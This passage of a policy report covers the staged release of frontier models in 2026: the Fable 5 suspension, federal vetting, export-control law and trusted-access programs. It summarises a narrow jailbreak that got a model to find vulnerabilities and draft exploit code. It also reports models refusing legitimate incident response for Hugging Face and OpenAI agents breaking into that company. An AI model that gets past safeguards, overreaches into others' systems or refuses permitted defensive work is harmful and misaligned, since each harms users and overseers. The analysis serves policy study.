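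The safeguards were missing on June 2 but ready on June 9. Anthropic presumably had most of the test results by June 2, since it said it had been improving the safeguards for months, so the most likely explanation is that it settled for less precision. On June 2 it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately broad, and Anthropic admitted that they would catch harmless requests. It chose to release the model sooner and narrow the safeguards later.

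That explains how Anthropic could release the model, but not why its public assessment changed so abruptly. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Nolan that it was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic had not published a threshold in advance, so nobody outside the company could check whether its safeguards had improved or its standard had fallen.

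The public release left the gap between Glasswing's partners and other defenders mostly in place. The broad classifiers have little effect on most users. According to Anthropic, more than 95 percent of sessions with Fable 5 never switched to Opus 4.8, but that figure includes people writing essays and spreadsheets. A security researcher would trigger the classifiers far more often. A hospital outside Glasswing could now use a model of this class for most of its work, but if it asked for help testing its own defenses, Opus 4.8 would often answer instead.

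Anthropic planned to narrow that gap with a trusted-access program for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the program had no clear timeline. Later that month, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

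## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: the US government decides who gets access

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models that their developers had judged ready for the public. It made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and it asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly. Both actions came within weeks of an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of advanced models.

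### The June 2 executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking skills and design a voluntary framework for government review. The NSA's director would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could submit those models for review and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get access next. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing.

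Under the order, the government would get access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) instead described this as a month before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last, so a developer that wanted two months with partners might give the government its model about three months before the public got it.

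A May draft had allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump postponed a signing ceremony that month because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the review was shortened to 30 days.

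The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury understood threats to banks but had little expertise in broader AI risks. It was unclear what would happen if officials and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. Formally, the developer could release the model anyway. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department, which had only a consultative role in the scheme, used a different power to restrict a model that was already public.

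### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Soon after, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the method only in general terms. The researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

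At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

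The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone, including Americans, who could legally have kept using both models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that both models were offline worldwide by midnight.

Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially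 halt all new model deployments".

The government's account comes mostly from Sacks, as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

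Anthropic's later tests contradict the claim about a cyber weapon. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it by trying the same tasks on another model. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

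### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26 Lutnick partly reversed the order, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a license to approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in addressing the risks, according to Fortune (2026).

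The model with fewer safeguards came back first. The government could vet the short list of organizations given access to it, but for Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards it had just questioned. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Some Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
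| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations | About 20 partners |
| July 1 | Public | Approved US organizations | About 20 partners |
| July 9 | Public | Approved US organizations | Public |

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The security benefit was probably small, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

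Anthropic's commitments to the government may matter more in the long run. It promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff helping with the testing. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with competitors on a common voluntary standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

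Anthropic also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score near the bottom on the first criterion. Neither the government nor Anthropic had such a scale on June 12.

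### GPT-5.6 Sol's 13-day preview

On June 26, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some organizations, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The model comes in three versions, and Sol is the most capable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. Quartz (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and called the list government-curated, but OpenAI didn't make clear whether officials had chosen the partners or only seen their names.

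OpenAI wrote that this process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the limit as the fastest route to a broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, chief executive Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

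OpenAI's own tests had placed Sol below its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The model found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also wrote that benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. That is a sensible argument for a preview, but Altman's post suggests that OpenAI held one only because the government asked.

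CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval, and he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. That process may have worked for OpenAI, but another company could learn little from it about what it would have to show to get approval.

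OpenAI released all three versions to the public on July 9 (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). Altman confirmed that day that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government owned part of OpenAI while deciding when OpenAI's competitors could launch, it would have a conflict of interest.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration discussed the details at the White House on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

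Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model for a review of up to 30 days, and should do so when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees apparently have limited access to it.

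Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Their exclusion may hurt American developers of open models if customers come to prefer closed models that the government has approved.

In September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for the AI review framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, such as which models it covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments.

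### Choosing users by nationality

In the earlier cases, developers chose the access tier, and restrictions usually loosened over time. Fable 5 went from public access to no customers in three days because of a government decision. Nationality was also a new criterion. OpenAI had limited some products to certain countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad.

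Nationality is a poor measure of whether someone is dangerous. The order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while barring a British hospital's security team. Rozenshtein notes that restricting foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government seems to have recognized this within two weeks. Its June 26 letter approved named organizations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic had recently extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries, but foreign organizations still appeared to lack Mythos 5 on July 9, when Quartz reported that only a narrow set of American organizations had it.

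R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a good objection to controls on downloadable weights, but Anthropic hosted Fable 5 and could turn it off in an evening.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

US export controls cover technology as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world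 was unprecedented.

The legal basis did not fit the restriction neatly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict access for foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

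The central question is whether answering a prompt "releases" a model's technology. An Anthropic employee with access to the weights has the technology itself, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case for export control. A customer only sends and receives text. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

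Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's skills through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. If that possibility doesn't make sharing an ordinary program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make giving access to a chatbot one.

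Another theory treats the model's answers as the controlled technology, because an answer could contain information needed to build a hacking tool. Under this theory, the technology is clearly released, since the user receives the answer. But the theory supports blocking only dangerous answers, while Lutnick restricted the models themselves. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

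The government therefore had a reasonable case for keeping foreign employees away from the weights but a weak one for cutting off customers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating with the government. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

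### Does a narrow jailbreak justify a recall?

There is a case for acting on even a narrow jailbreak. If a partner finds one within days, others may find worse ones, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, while the damage from a successful attack on a power grid may not be.

But the government should have asked how much uplift Amazon's jailbreak gave over the models that remained available. If Anthropic's tests are right, it gave essentially none. Developers can't currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a rule that treats any of them as grounds for recall would remove every advanced model from the market.

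The government also didn't apply such a rule consistently. GPT-5.5 had stayed public after Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it, a far more serious finding than Amazon's. Under a better test, the government would suspend a model when a jailbreak gives attackers substantial help that they couldn't get elsewhere. A universal jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's ability to write exploits would easily meet that test.

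Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic explained the different treatment. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June 12 order, though the administration's allies denied that the dispute had influenced it. A grudge against Anthropic would not explain the limits on GPT-5.6, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats those limits as an answer to whether the government was singling Anthropic out.

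### The case for a power to block releases

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but agreed that it should be able to block a release. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. The main argument for such a power is that developers profit from releasing models while other people bear much of the risk. Outsiders also had no way to check Anthropic's judgment that Fable 5 was ready.

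A statute could set out in advance what companies must show to get approval, and give courts a standard for reviewing the government's decisions. Neither was possible in June. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worried that secret rules could let an administration give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

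One difficulty is that a serious jailbreak might require action within hours, long before a public hearing could take place. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. If such an order expired after 14 days unless officials defended it in court, Commerce could still have shut off Fable 5 on June 12. But it would have had to present its evidence by June 26, four days before it actually lifted the controls.

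## Verified-user programs for cybersecurity and biology

In a trusted-access program, people or organizations apply, prove who they are and what they do, and get capabilities that the developer refuses to everyone else. By contrast, Anthropic picked the partners in Project Glasswing, and the US Commerce Department approved the organizations that could use Mythos 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run trusted-access programs for cybersecurity and also have arrangements for biologists.

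These programs exist because a classifier has little information about the person behind a request. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may ask for the same exploit as a criminal, in the same words. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so a developer can loosen its safeguards for people it has verified. Banks and employers have long checked people's identities, but intent is much harder to check, and none of the programs has a reliable way to do it.

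### From application to suspension

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check. Companies fill in a longer application form. OpenAI publishes the form and the contract, so outsiders can follow most of the process. Suppose a twelve-person firm that hospitals hire to test their networks wants to join.

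The firm identifies itself, names a contact person, describes its relationship with OpenAI and explains how it would use the program. The person submitting the form certifies that the answers are accurate and that they have authority to sign. OpenAI then checks that person's identity document and some basic facts about the business. The contract doesn't require a license or certificate, presumably because many good security researchers have neither. A false answer is a material breach of the contract, and so is failing to tell OpenAI when an answer stops being true.

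Once accepted, the firm may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorized security work. It may analyze malware, plan a simulated attack or look for vulnerabilities in a hospital's network. It may not break in without permission, steal passwords, copy out data, trick employees or help a sanctioned organization. Hospitals pay testers to try several of these things, so whether the firm may do them depends mostly on whether the hospital has agreed. The contract doesn't require the firm to show OpenAI that agreement before it starts, but OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time.

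OpenAI approves particular accounts and keys, and the customer firm is responsible for whatever anyone does with them. Only employees who need access may have it. The firm can't lend or sell the hospital its access without OpenAI's written consent, and it must report suspected misuse immediately. These rules address the kind of failure that affected Mythos Preview, where outsiders got in through a contractor, but they rely on the firm to notice the intruder.

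The contract lets OpenAI suspend the firm "in its sole discretion" without a refund, and it provides no notice period or appeal. If someone uses the firm's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the firm pays, and the liability limits in OpenAI's ordinary service agreement don't apply. This risk could ruin a twelve-person firm, though a large bank can absorb it.

OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners accepted unlimited liability too, but OpenAI negotiated each of those contracts separately. A program for thousands of users needs a standard contract, which means OpenAI knows much less about each user than it knew about Cornell. The terms should deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but they will do little to deter someone who applied under a false identity. OpenAI acknowledges on the application page that its checks won't prevent all misuse, and it also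 relies on other safeguards.

### Who can join and what they get

The three cybersecurity programs differ most in whom they accept.

| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Google: Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and companies | Security teams | Organizations, through their Google Cloud account team |
| Size | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned in April 2026 | Not stated on the Mythos 5.2 page | More than 650 partners in September 2026, hundreds more planned |
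| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals, and models trained for cybersecurity at higher tiers | Advanced cyber skills in Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Gemini models for cybersecurity, and Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails |
| What stays forbidden | Unauthorized attacks; sharing or selling access without consent | Not stated on the Mythos 5.2 page | Work that isn't for defense or academic research; sharing or selling access |

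OpenAI announced a large expansion of its verified-user program for cybersecurity on April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Ordinary members get existing models that refuse fewer ambiguous requests. Members who complete further verification can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive. It can also reverse-engineer compiled software, working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders do this to examine malware, but attackers can use it to look for flaws in commercial products. OpenAI therefore offered the model first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

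In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider program for defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*). Members of Daybreak Blue can use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol to find vulnerabilities, analyze malware and test patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Red covers more advanced defensive work and some offensive tasks.

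Passing these checks didn't guarantee access to the newest model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI at first gave only a handful of partners access to Astra's full cyber skills, including the US government and some companies already in the trusted-access program. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

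OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria for access and doesn't want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The application for companies falls short of that because it doesn't explain what would get a company accepted. Applicants can read what members may not do, but the only stated requirements are to fill out the form accurately and be willing to answer more questions.

OpenAI has also made an exception to its ban on resale. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved partners build the company's cyber models into their own security products and services. This could help the many organizations that have no security staff. But OpenAI then relies on each partner to know its customers, and the participant terms try to limit this kind of reliance on contractors and clients.

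Security teams can apply to Anthropic for access to advanced cyber capabilities in Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and future models, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organizations, and it offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Glasswing partners paid for Mythos Preview after their credits ran out.

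Anthropic's test scores show why a program like this can't cover only the Mythos models. The company reports results for Mythos 5.1 and for Opus 5.5 without safeguards on three tests, and Opus 5.5 is ahead on all of them:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% |

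A model that Anthropic had reserved for a few organizations was therefore weaker in these areas than Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed. When models improve this quickly, a developer that restricts models by name has to keep revising its list, so it makes more sense to restrict access to particular skills.

Google's program is more selective about applicants. Flynn (2026) announced Fairwind on September 2 in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners can use the models for tasks such as authorized attack simulations and malware analysis, but may give access only to their internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing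 teams. A freelance researcher can verify their identity with OpenAI but has no obvious way to join Fairwind.

The first model that Fairwind partners received was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a small model cheap enough to run repeatedly over a large codebase. In July, Google had restricted its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published selection criteria at that point. In Google's test on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, only eight more than the publicly available Gemini 3.5 Flash.

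### Who keeps a record of what users do

A verified user can turn malicious, and a thief can take over a verified account, so developers want to monitor how members use the models. Security teams have good reasons to object. Their prompts may contain a client's code and details of unfixed flaws, and an attacker who stole the stored prompts could use those flaws to break in.

Anthropic still stores prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default, but it is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers store this data on their own systems and run Anthropic's automated monitoring there. If it works, this could satisfy both Anthropic and its customers. Until it is available, some Cyber Verification Program customers whose contracts already let them avoid data retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. Without stored data, a developer can still screen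 requests as they arrive, but it can't search them later for an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic has therefore accepted a gap in its monitoring of its most capable cyber model to keep customers who care a great deal about confidentiality.

OpenAI warned in April that members might not be able to use its more permissive models with zero data retention. It was especially concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it may not see who the user is or what they are doing. The participant terms allow access through one such platform, Amazon Bedrock, and set no retention period of their own.

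During the July preview of CodeMender, the tool through which Google's partners run its cyber models, Google could keep session data for up to seven days, and customers could delete it sooner. CodeMender sent selected pieces of code and command results to Google but ran builds and exploit checks on the customer's machines. The seven-day limit protected customers' privacy, whereas Anthropic's 30-day retention period is meant to help it catch misuse. If an investigator learned of an attack two weeks afterwards, Google's session data would be gone. Fairwind partners must also track their own employees' use, which helps if one employee misuses the models but not if the whole organization is dishonest.

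### Gemini 4 Argon's 13 days with defenders

On September 30, 2026, Google announced its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, but withheld it from the public. It gave a version without cyber guardrails to trusted defenders in Fairwind and to its own teams. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported Google's claim that Argon could find, confirm and patch serious flaws without human help. The security company Wiz had used it to find a critical vulnerability in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. Google said earlier frontier models had missed the vulnerability, but it didn't name the software or say whether the flaw had been fixed.

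Google said it needed a phased release to make these capabilities available safely. It was still adjusting the guardrails based on early testers' feedback and strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Internal and external red teams had already tested those safeguards. Google had also built monitors that watch the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary, and it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Google was describing unfinished work, not a score that Argon had to reach. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, found no release date more exact than "soon".

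Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13, but only to paying customers. As of September 30, Google planned to start with paid API users and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, but the release also included the cheaper AI Pro plan from the first day (Mullick, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon AI model to public*). Fairwind partners kept the version without cyber guardrails, and Google planned to admit hundreds more partners. Like Anthropic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google moved from restricting a model to restricting some of its skills.

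Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers outside testing for cyber and biological risks and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. Publishing such a report is better than citing general confidence, which is what OpenAI did when it opened DALL-E 2.

Thirteen days is also a very short head start. Glasswing's serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so a flaw that a Fairwind partner found with Argon on the first day might still have been open when the public got the model. From then on, protection therefore depended mostly on the public version's guardrails.

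Google probably used those two weeks for more than safety work. Mullick lists Deloitte, LexisNexis, Ambience Healthcare and Isomorphic Labs among Argon's early testers, and none of the four is mainly a cybersecurity company. Google had abandoned another model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, after delays, and its competitors were steadily releasing products. In *Google's Gemini Argon 4 Is Now Available Worldwide*, Wright (2026) called this kind of phased release "part safety protocol, part self-promotion", which seems fair.

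### What is known about vetting errors

The best evidence concerns legitimate defenders whom models refused to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. The most striking example came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Forlini, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to help it respond, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead.

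The models' safeguards made that error, not the people who vet applicants, but it also shows a weakness in the programs. Verification helps only defenders who have applied in advance. A company that discovers an intruder can't wait for a background check, and companies with the smallest security teams are the least likely to have applied. A developer could offer provisional access during an emergency, but that would give attackers a reason to fake emergencies.

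The problem may grow as developers become more cautious, because defenders outside the program lose more when public models refuse more requests. In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI presented this as progress in refusing inappropriate requests but admitted that Astra might also refuse legitimate ones.

There is less evidence about unsuitable people gaining access. OpenAI planned in August to strengthen Daybreak's barriers to unauthorized users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. OpenAI evidently saw room for improvement, but that doesn't mean anyone had gained unauthorized access. The clearest case of unauthorized use still involves Mythos Preview, which the intruders reached without applying for access.

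OpenAI's April post gives a target number of members, and Google's launch post gives its actual number of partners. Neither reports how many applicants the company rejected or how many members it later suspended. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 gives no admission criteria and no numbers. Without rejection counts, nobody outside Google can tell whether its 650 partners were the best of several thousand applicants or everyone who applied. Publishing rejection and suspension counts every quarter would reveal almost nothing to attackers, and it would let outsiders see whether a program was refusing hospitals or admitting people with little scrutiny.

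### Life-science programs

Anthropic's Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, so a vaccine researcher may run into its safeguards daily. To avoid them, researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't explain on its Mythos page what applicants to this program or the cybersecurity program have to prove.

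Anthropic described its plans for biomedical researchers in June, and the technology site devtake reported that the company would lift the biology safeguards for them but keep the cybersecurity ones. This design is sensible because a virologist rarely needs to write exploits, and a hacker who stole the virologist's login would get little help with hacking.

The safeguards have only a small effect on average performance in scientific research. Fable 5.2, the public model, scored 74.6 percent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3 percent. But an average over many fields can change little even when performance in one field drops sharply. Someone who studies dangerous viruses might find the public model useless for most of their work.

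In 2025, OpenAI set up a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offers a less restricted model to some vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences. Google DeepMind's version is part of a bioresilience program that aims to improve disease surveillance, vaccine design and outbreak response. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reported that the company was giving trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organizations more access to its models and had built more than 15 partnerships in a year.

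Under Google's safety framework, these are "low-risk" restricted releases, not public deployments. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company's models had not reached the critical level for biology, and that Google would not launch a model at that level without suitable safeguards. The label is reasonable as long as the models stay below that level. Limiting access to a small number of users would not make the release of a more capable model low-risk, because in biology one malicious user could cause serious harm.

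### Why biology is harder to restrict

A head start of a few weeks helps defenders far less in biology than in software. When Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox, Mozilla fixed them and sent the fix to its users, so the skill that made the model dangerous also helped make the browser safer. Knowing how to make a virus spread more easily doesn't give anyone a vaccine against it. Developing, testing and distributing one takes months at best, and many people may refuse it. Trusted researchers can use a head start to improve surveillance or design vaccines, but they can't eliminate the population's vulnerability in that time.

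Restricting access is easier in biology than in cybersecurity in one respect, because far fewer people need the dangerous skills. Almost every organization with a network has a reason to test it, which is why OpenAI wants thousands of verified defenders. Only a small number of laboratories have a good reason to ask how to modify a dangerous pathogen, and most of them belong to institutions with biosafety committees that a developer can contact. A biology program can therefore be small, slow and strict, while a cybersecurity program run that way would be useless. The difficult cases are people outside those laboratories, such as the many biologists whose ordinary questions about viruses look similar to dangerous ones.

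The larger difficulty is that biologists use biological design tools as well as chatbots. These specialist models predict or generate proteins, DNA and other molecules, and many have open weights. In 2025, for example, the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, published Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but anyone who has the weights can try to train the model on them.

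In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to restrict access to AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules. At first, scientists could use it only through a website. After many of them complained that they couldn't check or build on the work, the company released the code that November and offered the weights to academics who applied. The same month, a group at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. Safety was not the only motive for the restriction, since DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs has a drug discovery business. The case still shows how quickly a capable university group can build an alternative to a tool that a company restricts.

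The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction and biological threats, has proposed managed access for biological AI tools. Developers would leave low-risk tools open and check users more strictly as a tool's potential for harm increased. This requires deciding which tools are risky. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, ranked biological AI tools by their potential for misuse and found that most of those in the highest category were already fully open.

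Managed access comes too late for those tools and could cover only their successors. The developers of these successors are often university researchers, who have no staff to check identity documents or watch for misuse. Journals and funders also encourage them to publish everything. A funder or a government could host the riskiest new tools for them and vet users, which would at least keep the weights in one place. Access would be slower than downloading a file, and researchers would have to accept the delay for every tool on the list, including those that turned out to be harmless.

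## Models for governments and national security only

Some models are available only to governments. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a family of models for US national security agencies, in June 2025, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have also supplied models to the Pentagon. All four companies were already selling similar models to the public, so a lack of safety evidence mostly doesn't explain why these models are restricted. The companies were serving a customer that works on classified networks and wants fewer refusals. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed how much control a developer can keep over a model once a government is using it.

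### What the government versions allow

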